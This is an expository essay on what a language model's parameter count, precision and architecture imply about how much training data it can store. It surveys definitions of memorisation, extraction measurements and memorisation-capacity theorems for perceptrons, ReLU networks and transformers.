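# What a Model's Parameter Count and Capacity Imply About What It Has Stored or Computes

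## Parameters, bits and the claims that size is used to support

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes them a little at a time until the function's outputs fit the training examples. A network's size usually means its number of parameters, so an "8B" language model has about 8 billion. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, which limits how much information the network can hold about its training data. The arrangement of the parameters in layers limits how much calculation the network can do in one run.

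People use both limits to argue about models that nobody has looked inside. A lawyer may argue that an image generator is too small to hold copies of the pictures it was trained on. A researcher may argue that a small network that correctly answers every question of some kind must be computing the answers, because it could not store them all. These arguments are attractive because they often require only a parameter count and some arithmetic. How much they can show depends on what the units measure.

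### Parameters, precision and experts

The straight line *y = wx + b* has two parameters, *w*, which sets the slope, and *b*, which sets the height. Fitting the line to data means choosing those two numbers. A language model's parameters are also adjustable numbers, but there are vastly more of them. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, is an old model, but Meta published all the figures needed for the calculations below. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the network has 32 layers and represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Its vocabulary has 128,000 entries, and a table holds a starting list for each one. This table alone has 128,000 × 4,096 parameters, or about 524 million.

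Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* shows the weights being loaded in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, so each parameter can take at most 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different values. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b stores most of its parameters at only 4.25 bits each, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

gpt-oss-120b also has two parameter counts, 116.8 billion in total and 5.1 billion active for any one token of text. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that its layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Llama 3.1 8B is *dense*, meaning that every token passes through essentially the whole network. Llama 3.1 8B therefore applies more parameters to each token than gpt-oss-120b does, even though gpt-oss-120b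 has more than fourteen times as many in total.

A limit on how much a model can store has to use the total parameter count, because an expert that is idle for one token can still hold information used for another. Only the active parameters count towards a limit on the work done for one token. The storage limit also depends on precision, so the label "120B" is not enough to calculate either limit. OpenAI's file for the larger model is 60.8 GiB (about 65 GB), or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter on average. It is about four times the size of the Llama weights, although the model has more than fourteen times as many parameters.

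### Tokens and forward passes

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Meta's tokens average 3.94 characters on a sample of English, so a page of 4,000 characters is about 1,000 tokens.

A *forward pass* is one run of the network from input to output. Given the words "The capital of France is", a single pass through Llama's 32 layers produces a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens that might come next. The surrounding software picks one (very likely "Paris"), adds it to the text and runs the network again, so a ten-token answer takes ten passes. Every pass uses the same number of layers, however hard the question is, but a model that writes out intermediate steps gets more passes. Claims about what a model "can compute" often don't specify whether the computation takes place in one pass or over several.

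### Bits and entropy

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) measures information in bits. A device with two stable positions can store one bit, and *N* such devices can store *N* bits, because together they have 2ᴺ possible states and log₂ 2ᴺ = *N*. In the paper's teletype example, each symbol is one of 32 equally available symbols, so it represents five bits, since 2⁵ = 32.

Outcomes are rarely equally likely, and that is where entropy comes in. The entropy of a source is the average number of bits needed to record one of its outcomes when the probabilities are known:

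*H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)*

Shannon describes an artificial language with five letters. If each has probability 0.2, a letter carries log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the average falls to 2.12 bits, because a good code can use fewer binary digits for the common letter and more for the rare ones. English has far more structure (E is more common than Q, and TH than XP), so its entropy per letter is well below the maximum for an alphabet of its size.

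The word "bit" has two uses here. It can measure storage, as when a 16-bit parameter occupies sixteen binary places in memory, or it can measure how much information about the training data the parameter carries. A 16-bit parameter can carry at most sixteen bits of that information, and it may carry close to none.

### The basic sum

Eight billion parameters at 16 bits each take up 128 billion bits, or 16 GB. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so it has one bit for every 117 tokens of training text, or roughly half a dozen lines of print.

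The gap in bytes depends on how one measures the text. At 3.94 characters per token and one byte per character, 15 trillion tokens are about 59 TB, some 3,700 times the size of the model. This estimate applies the English sample's ratio to the whole corpus, which also contains code and other languages. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) opens with a similar comparison but puts the model at 32 GB and the text at 7 TB. The 32 GB figure fits 32-bit parameters. The 7 TB figure comes to under four bits per token, which looks too low for uncompressed text. The discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the corpus could be compressed to one bit per token, it would still be 117 times the size of the weights.

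So the model does not contain all of its training text word for word, but this calculation does not rule out that it contains any particular passage. A novel of 100,000 tokens, stored uncompressed as a list of vocabulary entries at 17 bits each, needs 1.7 million bits. The weights have room for about 75,000 novels of that length.

### Three claims that rest on size

People use sums of this kind to support three different conclusions.

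A model's size is sometimes used to argue that it cannot have stored a particular work. EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, argued in a legal analysis that the image generator Stable Diffusion cannot be storing copies of all its training images, because it is four gigabytes in size and was trained on more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image. EFF explicitly set aside the question of whether the model stores a copy of *any* of them. People who repeat the argument often omit this reservation, which may be what matters in a copyright case.

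*The model must be calculating, because a table of answers would not fit.* *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that, for several sizes of a problem in clock arithmetic, the smallest networks to reach near-perfect accuracy had slightly fewer parameters than memorising the dataset should take. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had found a more compact algorithm. But the comparison relies on an estimate of how much such networks can store, and the networks fell only slightly below that threshold, so a modest error in the estimate would remove the gap.

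A related argument reaches the same conclusion without using size. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a model learned to calculate the slope of a line from training data that covered fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems. It then got 60% right on problems drawn from the full range, although memorising every training problem would have covered under 4% of the test. This argument is stronger than the one from size because it needs no estimate of capacity, but it requires knowing what was in the training data, and outsiders rarely know that.

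*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts sceptical arguments by the computational limitation they invoke. One type is "insufficient representational capacity", the claim that a model is too small to do a task. An evaluator would be making this claim if they held that a 32-layer network could not carry out a hundred dependent steps of arithmetic before its first output token. The paper rightly separates this from unlearnability, because a network may have parameter settings that would solve a task even if training never finds them. Only the absence of any such setting is due to size and architecture.

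### An upper limit, a lower limit and the space between

The ceiling on storage follows from Shannon's counting. A file of 128 billion bits has a finite number of possible states, 2 to the power of 128 billion. If two different training sets would have led to the same state, nothing in the file can reveal which of them the developer used. The file can therefore separate at most that many training sets, which is another way of saying that it carries at most 128 billion bits about the one it came from. Morris and colleagues put this as an inequality: what a trained model stores about its particular examples cannot exceed the entropy of the trained model. With *N* parameters at *b* bits each,

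*information stored ≤ H(trained model) ≤ N × b*

No training method can exceed this limit. The limit is also loose, since trained networks appear to hold far less than the format allows (about 3.6 bits per parameter in measurements by Morris and colleagues). It applies only to the weights, so a product that searches the web before it answers can draw on as much text as the web contains.

Correct answers put a lower bound on how much information a model stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) calculates that a university's founding year takes about 9 bits to specify if it could be any of the roughly 500 years between 1500 and 2025. Suppose a model gives the right year for a thousand obscure universities without looking them up. Together those years take about 9,000 bits, if they are spread evenly and do not depend on one another. Nobody can derive a founding year from general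 principles, so the model must store at least that much.

Before treating a model's accuracy as evidence of what it has stored or computed, we have to subtract what easy guesses would score. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* also describes a model with 70 million parameters that learned to name the largest of 30 whole numbers between 0 and 99. It reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 distinct examples, out of some 10⁶⁰ possible lists. But the largest number in such a list is 99 about 26% of the time, so a program that always printed "99" would be right that often while storing almost nothing.

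The lower limit drops much further when a rule produces the answers. For example, addition on a clock with 113 hours has 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and each answer carries log₂ 113, or 6.8 bits, so a full table of answers needs about 87,000 bits. The rule fits in a sentence: add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. A network that gets every pair right must hold something equivalent to the rule, but it need not hold 87,000 bits. Correct behaviour proves only that the network holds at least as many bits as the shortest description that would produce that behaviour, and for most interesting behaviour nobody knows that length.

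Several mechanisms can usually fit between the two limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a small example using addition on a five-hour clock. The training examples are 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores the three answers and a network that has learned to add both score perfectly on them, and differ only on pairs outside the training set, such as 2 + 4. Correct answers to familiar questions therefore cannot distinguish recall from calculation. Even a word-perfect output need not come from memory, because, as Morris and colleagues point out, a model can answer an addition problem correctly without ever having seen it.

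Showing that a network is too small to store the full table does not rule out a smaller table or a mixture of stored cases and rough rules. On the 113-hour clock, *a + b* always equals *b + a*, so a network could store 6,441 answers instead of 12,769 and still get everything right. It would use that one regularity and look up the rest.

A model with enough room to store a table of its training examples does not necessarily use one. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* measured the delay between when a network fits its training examples and when it also succeeds on unseen ones. (A long delay is called *grokking*.) The smaller networks showed no delay, even when their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise the dataset.

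### What an outsider has to go on

All this matters more because people often cannot easily inspect the models they argue about. An open-weight model can be inspected in principle, but tracing how it arrives at one answer is slow, specialised work, whereas calculating from its size takes a minute. Most outsiders who deal with a commercial model have only an API, through which they send and receive text, and perhaps a parameter count. A claimant who wants to know whether a model holds her book has little else to start from, and neither does an evaluator trying to tell whether a high mathematics score reflects calculation or remembered answers.

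Li notes that the developers of the leading closed models do not disclose parameter counts, and that estimates from price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The ceiling *N × b* therefore cannot be calculated for these models. Li reverses the inference and estimates a model's parameter count from the obscure facts it gets right, with a margin of about threefold in either direction.

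## What it means for a model to have memorised something

The ceiling *N × b* limits how much information a model's weights can hold about its training data as a whole, but a claimant usually wants to know whether the model has memorised one particular text. Researchers have defined memorisation in several ways, and the same text can count as memorised under one definition but not under another.

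Four hard cases show the differences. Two come from Morris and colleagues: a training example containing a request for 2¹⁰⁰ and the 31-digit answer, and the word "cat" repeated a thousand times, which a model will output if asked. The other two are a famous quotation, which may occur thousands of times in the training data, and a formulaic notice whose copies differ in little except the names.

### Getting the text back out

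One of the most widely used tests splits a training text in two and checks whether the model produces the second part when prompted with the first. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model, prompted with *p*, produces *s* exactly. The model must decode greedily, taking the most probable token at every step. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. In the experiments, *s* was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words.

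The test takes little compute, but the result depends heavily on the prompt. On a sample weighted towards duplicated text, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model using 50 tokens of context, and 65% from the same model using 450.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call this "discoverable" memorisation. They call a training example "extractable" if an attacker without access to the training set can construct any prompt that makes the model produce it. They prompted models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and searched the training data for the outputs, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens. They chose 50 by doubling the longest run, 25 tokens, that new news articles shared with an older training set, direct quotations aside. They also discarded repetitive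 output such as lists of numbers. This extra rule would remove the thousand cats, which otherwise meet the definition of extractable.

Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model is quite likely to produce. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe a 50-token passage in which the correct token ranked first for the first 36 steps and second at the next. Greedy decoding took the wrong token there and never recovered, although random sampling produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time. They therefore count a text as (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* attempts with its true prefix produce it at least once with probability *p* or more. If one attempt succeeds with probability *q*, the condition is

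*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p*

The passage above has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in 14 attempts. From a sample of Enron emails in the training data of Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3%, and the sampling method extracted 9.04% with unlimited attempts. Such a permissive definition might count lucky guesses as memorisation, so Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails the model had not seen. After 500,000 attempts, with *p* set at 0.9, the rate was 4.4% for the training emails and 0.3% for the unseen ones.

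Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, allow any prompt but require it to be short. Their measure is the *adversarial compression ratio*:

*ACR = tokens in the text ÷ tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it*

A string counts as memorised if its ratio is above 1, meaning that the shortest prompt that produces it has fewer tokens than the string itself. An automatic search looks for that prompt by swapping tokens in and out, and the result is often gibberish. With Pythia 1.4B, the search found prompts shorter than the text for almost half of a set of famous quotations, but never for random tokens or for sentences from news articles published after training. The measure is also hard to evade. When a chat model was instructed not to give famous quotations, ordinary requests failed, but an optimised prompt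 of nearly the same length as before still retrieved the test quotation.

However, a short prompt is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used the method on Llama 2 13B to compress a line widely attributed to the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They then compressed a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended, so the model could not have memorised it.

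One reason this can happen is that a prompt with fewer tokens than the text may still carry more bits. The search can choose each prompt token freely from the vocabulary, so with Llama 3.1's 128,000 entries each token can carry up to 17 bits. If a good model needs four bits per token of ordinary English, ten prompt tokens could in principle specify a 40-token sentence that the model had never seen.

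### Comparing with text the model never saw

Reproducing a text is evidence of memorisation only if the model would have done worse without having trained on it, and all these tests lack that comparison. Cooper and colleagues used an even simpler prompt, which asked a version of the open model OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages word for word. The model repeated training passages and unseen passages at equal rates.

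Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turn that into a definition. The counterfactual memorisation of a text *x* is

*mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x*

The memorisation score of a text *x* is how much training on *x* raises a model's accuracy, measured as the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. It was estimated with 400 small models for each dataset, each trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A news item set in capital letters scored 0.65, a gain of 65 percentage points. A formulaic notice about stock options scored 0.04, because models that had not trained on it learned the same wording from hundreds of near-copies. Some very difficult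 texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them failed to learn them.

A stricter variant, *contextual* memorisation, compares the model's performance on *x* with the best performance on *x* at any stage of training without it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with measures based on recall alone, which count even common phrases such as "Good morning" as memorised.

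Training 400 copies of a commercial model to settle a dispute about one book is impractical. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a substitute that requires no retraining. It divides the probability of the ending *s* after its true prefix *p* by the average probability of *s* after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If "John Doe" is a likely continuation of almost any crime report, the ratio is low and the text does not count as memorised. In the largest Llama and OPT models examined, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a plain extraction test had labelled as memorised did not count as memorised under this measure.

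That range shows how much a count can depend on the definition, but the ratio corrects for only one kind of false positive. A model that computed the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ by multiplication would pass the test as easily as one that had stored them, because those digits almost never follow a random prefix.

The comparison that Cooper and colleagues propose can handle calculation too, if the investigator chooses the right controls. They score *N* texts that resemble the suspect text but were not in the training data, and then compute

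*p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)*

If none of 999 controls matches the suspect text, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. To test whether a model has memorised 2¹⁰⁰, suitable controls would be powers of the same length that are not in the training data. If the model gets those right too, its correct answer for 2¹⁰⁰ is not evidence of memorisation. On Wikipedia text, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.5% of ten-token endings from its training data, and unseen endings roughly a quarter as often. A study of such short passages without controls would therefore substantially overstate memorisation.

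The background rate, at which models complete passages they haven't seen, varies widely between settings. Morris and colleagues trained small models on web text from which they had removed all duplicates. With a large enough training set, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. In the Enron experiment, the unseen emails were almost never generated. The models, texts and amount of duplication all differed between the two experiments, so the results are compatible, but neither rate can replace a comparison on the text in dispute.

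### Measuring memorisation in bits

None of these definitions gives a quantity that can be set against the size of a file. Morris and colleagues start from one that can, the *mutual information* between the training data *X* and the trained model *M*:

*I(X, M) = H(X) − H(X | M)*

*H(X)* is the entropy of the data, and *H(X | M)* is the uncertainty about the data that remains once you have the model. The difference is the total information the model reveals about its training data.

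For example, suppose a dataset has 100 strings of 20 bits. Every string starts with the same ten random bits, and the other ten are random for each string. The dataset's entropy is 10 + 100 × 10 = 1,010 bits. If a model stores the shared opening and the endings of the first 30 strings, the other 70 endings remain unknown, so *H(X | M)* is 700 bits and the mutual information is 1,010 − 700 = 310 bits.

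Ten of those 310 bits describe the pattern that all the strings share, and we would not want to call them memorisation of any particular string. To separate them, the definition conditions on a *reference* *R*, which stands for the true process that generated the data:

*unintended memorisation = H(X | R) − H(X | R, M)*

Here *R* is the common opening. Someone who knows *R* still has 1,000 bits of uncertainty, and the model reduces that to 700, so unintended memorisation is 300 bits. Subtracting this from the mutual information leaves 10 bits, which the definition counts as generalisation.

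Entropy describes a random process, but an investigator has one trained model and one text. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. *K(x | R)* is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text *x* given access to the reference *R*. The unintended memorisation of *x* is *K(x | R) − K(x | R, M)*, the number of bits by which access to the trained model *M* shortens that program.

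This version provably agrees on average with the entropy version, up to a constant. The constant depends on how long a description is needed to capture the joint behaviour of texts and trained models, and for a single short passage it could exceed the quantity being measured.

No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the last step is an estimate. A technique called arithmetic coding can use a language model's predictions to compress a text, and a text to which the model gives probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits. When both models are available, the estimate uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. The formula then reduces to

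*estimated memorisation of x = log₂ (probability under M ÷ probability under R), or zero if that is negative*

If the reference gives a passage probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the estimate is 60 bits.

### Why the total is limited by size

The entropy version comes with a proposition about a dataset of *n* examples drawn independently from the same source:

*sum of the unintended memorisation of each example ≤ unintended memorisation of the dataset ≤ H(M)*

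The right-hand inequality is the storage ceiling described earlier. The left-hand one holds because the examples are independent once the reference is known, so no stored bit can count in full towards two of them. But the sum can understate what the model has stored about the examples together. For example, a model that recorded only whether two random bits were equal would hold one bit about the pair and none about either bit alone.

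Together, the two inequalities mean that the bits of unintended memorisation, added up over every training example, cannot exceed the size of the model file. The proposition also lets researchers measure capacity by training on random data until the total stops rising. Morris and colleagues obtained their figure of 3.6 bits per parameter this way.

The number of texts that can be extracted from a model is not limited by its capacity. A model that could multiply reliably might reproduce more multiplication problems than its weights have bits, and a model that repeats a passage when asked can reproduce almost any text.

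The limit on unintended memorisation depends on the examples being independent. If the same paragraph appears a thousand times and the reference does not account for the repetition, the sum counts one stored paragraph a thousand times.

### Four texts, four sets of verdicts

The table assumes that each text was in the training data and that the model reproduces it. The last row uses the likelihood estimate.

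| Does it count as memorised? | 2¹⁰⁰ and its answer | "Cat" 1,000 times | Famous quotation | Formulaic notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from the true prefix, greedy or sampled | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extraction by any prompt | Yes | Yes, unless a filter removes it | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial compression | Yes, if the prompt has fewer tokens than the answer | Yes | Yes, if the search succeeds | Yes, if the search succeeds |
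| Counterfactual memorisation | No, if the model can calculate it or saw other copies | No | No | No |
| Unintended memorisation | Depends on whether the reference can do the sum | Hardly at all | Depends on whether the reference has seen it | Hardly at all |

Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the second column, noting that the prompt "count from 1 to 1000" gets a very high compression ratio. They leave such cases in a grey area because their concern is creative work. That is reasonable for a copyright test, but not for an argument about storage, which must distinguish a stored answer from a calculated one.

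The definitions disagree most about the famous quotation. Its counterfactual score is near zero because removing one copy out of thousands has almost no effect, yet the model can recite it. The low score is the right answer for someone worried that a single private letter has leaked into a model, but it is misleading as an estimate of what the weights hold, because a model could score near zero on every document in its training data and still contain many widely copied texts.

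The definition by Kolmogorov complexity and the estimate used in its place can give different answers for 2¹⁰⁰. A very short program prints its digits, so *K(x | R)* is small whichever reference we use, and almost nothing is left to count as memorised. The estimate doesn't depend on that program, but on the probabilities that two language models assign to the digits.

### The choice of reference

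A random 31-digit number takes about 103 bits to write down. Suppose the trained model gives the right digits of 2¹⁰⁰ with near certainty. If the reference model cannot do the calculation and spreads its guesses evenly, the estimate is about 103 bits of memorisation. If the reference model also gets the answer right, the estimate is zero. The trained model is the same in both cases, and neither estimate depends on whether it calculated or remembered the answer.

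Choosing a reference is easy for random strings, because the experimenter knows exactly how the data were generated. Nobody knows the true distribution of English text, so Morris and colleagues use two stand-ins: a model of the same size trained on the entire dataset, and an "oracle", the model that compresses the test text best, which may have many more parameters. With the oracle as reference, measured memorisation rose at first as the training set grew, then fell as the smaller model began to generalise and to predict worse on average than the oracle.

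A reference that is too weak inflates the estimate, because general skill is counted as memorisation. In the invented dataset, if the reference did not account for the common opening, the estimate would include 20 bits for each of the 30 stored strings and 10 bits for each of the other 70. The total would be 1,300 bits, although the model holds only 310. The proposition remains true, but the estimate no longer measures the quantity that the proposition limits.

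A strong reference model can make the estimate of memorisation too low. For their text experiments, Morris and colleagues chose reference models trained on a much larger collection that included the smaller model's training data, so the references had seen the same text. If both models can recite a passage, the estimate is zero. This matters little when each passage is a tiny part of a huge deduplicated collection, but it matters more for a famous novel. For the most capable models, there may also be no stronger model to use as a reference.

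To judge how much of a text a model has memorised, we would want a reference model that is equally capable but has never seen the text. Morris and colleagues note that counterfactual memorisation is a case of their definition in which the reference is another model of the same family. This again requires retraining, and someone must still decide what to leave out of the reference's training data. If only one copy of a famous quotation is left out, almost none of the bits needed to specify it count as memorised, whereas nearly all of them do if every copy is left out.

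## How much a network could store in principle

Choosing a reference is not a problem when the answers to be memorised are random, such as the results of coin tosses. Theorists therefore ask how many arbitrary answers a network could store with the best possible parameters.

### Counting the settings

Let *P* be the number of parameters, *b* the number of bits in each, and *N* the number of inputs to memorise. (In the earlier formula *N × b*, *N* stood for parameters.) As in the earlier argument about file size, we count states. The network has 2ᵇᴾ possible settings and can compute at most that many different functions. Tossing a coin for each of the *N* inputs can produce 2ᴺ different lists of yes/no labels. An architecture that has a setting for every one of those lists needs at least as many settings as there are lists:

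*2ᵇᴾ ≥ 2ᴺ, so bP ≥ N*

Llama 3.1 8B has 128 billion bits in its parameters, so it cannot fit every possible yes-or-no labelling of more than 128 billion inputs. If each answer is instead one of 128,000 tokens, it takes 17 bits, and the limit falls to about 7.5 billion inputs.

The inequality applies when a network must be able to reproduce any labelling. A particular labelling may need hardly any storage, for instance if every answer is "yes", but such cases are rare. When *N* exceeds *bP* by only 20, the network's possible settings can produce at most one labelling in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

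For large *N*, a network that can score 90% on any labelling still needs at least 0.53*N* bits, over half of what a perfect score requires. Each setting of the network gives one list of answers, which is at least 90% right for every labelling that differs from it in at most a tenth of the places. There are about 2 to the power 0.47*N* such labellings, out of 2 to the power *N* in total, so at least 2 to the power 0.53*N* settings are needed to cover them all.

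Some parameter settings are redundant because they produce the same function. For example, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, this wastes about 8,500 bits. If each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights at 16 bits, the layer has 16 million bits, so this kind of redundancy barely reduces the maximum it could store.

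*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves a version of the limit for ReLU networks, whose neurons output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. The bound is proportional to *Pb + P* log *P*. The second term accounts for recording which neurons each weight connects, because the proof allows the wiring to vary. This term is not needed for a model with a fixed architecture.

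### Two labels per weight

The counting limit depends only on how many bits a network has, not on how it uses them. For the simplest network, the single-layer perceptron, we know an exact limit that takes the architecture into account. A perceptron multiplies each of *P* input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total is positive and "no" otherwise. If we picture the inputs as points in *P*-dimensional space, the weights define a flat boundary through the origin, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. The perceptron can learn a labelling only if some such boundary separates the inputs labelled "yes" from those labelled "no".

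Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number of separable labellings of *N* points:

*C(N, P) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose P−1) ]*

The formula is now known by Cover's name, usually with the date of his 1965 paper, although he credited it to several earlier authors. It assumes that the points are in *general position*, meaning that any *P* or fewer of them are linearly independent. In two dimensions, this rules out two points on the same line through the origin.

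Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first *N* points. If one of the boundaries that produce it passes exactly through the new point, tilting that boundary slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that split in two is *C(N, P−1)*. This gives

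*C(N+1, P) = C(N, P) + C(N, P−1)*

A single point has two possible labels, and applying the rule repeatedly produces the formula. With two weights and four points, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 separable labellings out of 16.

That is exactly half, and the same happens whenever *N* = 2*P*, because the sum then contains the first half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients. For large networks, the fraction drops abruptly around this point. A perceptron with 1,000 weights can separate about 99% of the labellings of 1,900 points, but fewer than 2% of the labellings of 2,100. Cover also considers random examples that arrive one by one. The number that the perceptron can separate before it fails has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get *P* heads, which averages 2*P*.

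A perceptron can store about two arbitrary yes/no labels per weight. Each label is one bit, which gives the often-quoted figure of two bits per weight.

The weights in this theorem are real numbers with unlimited digits, so the figure of two bits per weight is unrelated to file size. The perceptron's capacity is limited because a flat boundary can divide points in only so many ways. A perceptron can still express more labellings than two bits per weight would suggest. With ten points per weight, it can separate about 2 to the power 4.7*P* labellings, far more than at two points per weight. But there are 2 to the power 10*P* possible labellings, so it can almost never fit one chosen at random.

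### Memorising with √N parameters

Deeper networks can, in theory, store far more per parameter. Vardi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with roughly √*N* parameters can fit any labels on *N* inputs. ("Roughly" here and below ignores constants and logarithmic factors.) Their proof assumes a minimum distance between inputs. An earlier theorem shows that without some such assumption, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to *N*.

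The proof builds the network as a lookup table that packs many entries into a single weight. Suppose there are a million inputs. The first layers turn each input into a single, distinct number. The designer sorts these numbers and divides them into about 1,000 groups of 1,000. For each group, the designer writes the 1,000 input numbers one after another as the digits of one enormous whole number, does the same with the 1,000 labels, and stores the two results as weights, each holding 1,000 entries. When an input arrives, the network finds its group and fetches the two enormous numbers. It then reads through the digits of the first until it reaches the entry that matches the input, and outputs the corresponding digits of the second.

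Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, extend the result to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each input is a sequence of tokens with one label to memorise, as in predicting the next token. The extra difficulty is telling *N* sequences apart when they may share most of their tokens. One part of the network assigns a number to each token, and a single attention layer (the component that combines information from different positions) averages those numbers. With suitable token numbers, the average differs for every sequence and can serve as its identification number. The remaining layers then look up the label as Vardi and colleagues describe.

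Roughly √*N* parameters are therefore enough, and the length of the sequences hardly matters. If every token in a sequence of length *n* has its own label, the requirement rises to roughly √(*nN*).

An average doesn't depend on order, so the theorem requires two sequences to have the same label if one is a rearrangement of the other and both end in the same token. For example, "Ann paid Bob today" and "Bob paid Ann today" must have the same label. Practical language models avoid this restriction by giving the network information about each token's position.

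Kajitsuka and Sato also prove that a transformer needs at least a constant multiple of √*N* parameters to be able to produce every yes/no labelling of *N* sequences. This holds even if the parameters have unlimited precision, so √*N* can't be lowered much.

### Parameters a gigabyte long

These theorems seem to contradict the counting limit. Eight billion is the square root of 6.4 × 10¹⁹, so a transformer with eight billion parameters should be able to memorise labels for about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ sequences. The counting limit for a 16-bit model of that size is 1.28 × 10¹¹ sequences, which is 500 million times fewer.

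The difference comes entirely from precision. The construction packs long lists into single weights, so each weight needs enough digits to hold its list. Kajitsuka and Sato calculate that their roughly √*N* parameters need roughly √*N* bits each, so the whole network takes about *N* bits, which is what the counting limit requires for *N* yes/no labels. In the example, each of the eight billion parameters would be eight billion bits long, or 1 GB, and the model file would take 8 billion GB.

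Vardi and colleagues show that networks can't avoid this trade-off between parameters and precision. To memorise *N* labels with *N*¹⁻ᵋ parameters, where ε is between 0 and ½, a network needs roughly *N*ᵋ bits per parameter, and that many is enough. For a million labels, this means roughly a million parameters of 1 bit each, 32,000 of 32 bits, or 1,000 of 1,000 bits. The trade-off ends there, because with fewer than √*N* parameters no amount of precision is enough.

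The √*N* theorems do not let a model with ordinary 16-bit parameters exceed the counting limit. It can hold at most 16 arbitrary labels per parameter, and doubling that maximum requires doubling either the number of parameters or the number of bits in each.

The networks in these proofs are also very different from practical ones. The transformer is only 14 numbers wide, so with eight billion parameters it would have millions of layers. The saving in parameters requires depth. Vardi and colleagues find that a ReLU network limited to *L* layers needs roughly *N/L* parameters to memorise *N* labels, however precise the parameters are. With a few dozen layers, that is far more than √*N* for large *N*.

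Even with unlimited depth and precision, the saving may appear only for enormous datasets. If we set the hidden constants in the ReLU theorem to one, its depth formula gives about 14,000 layers for a million inputs. Each layer has up to 12 neurons and 156 parameters, so the network could have about two million parameters, more than the number of labels.

### The file, the architecture and the training

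"Capacity" can mean the size of the file, the range of functions the architecture can express, or the amount the network stores through training. These can differ greatly. A perceptron with 1,000 weights at 32 bits each takes 32,000 bits to store, but it can fit only about 2,000 arbitrary labels because its boundary is flat.

Cover notes that the standard training procedure for a perceptron is guaranteed to find a separating boundary in a finite number of steps if one exists, so training can reach everything the architecture allows. The √*N* constructions have no such guarantee. The proofs specify the weights digit by digit, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error. Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can memorise *N* examples with far fewer than *N* parameters.

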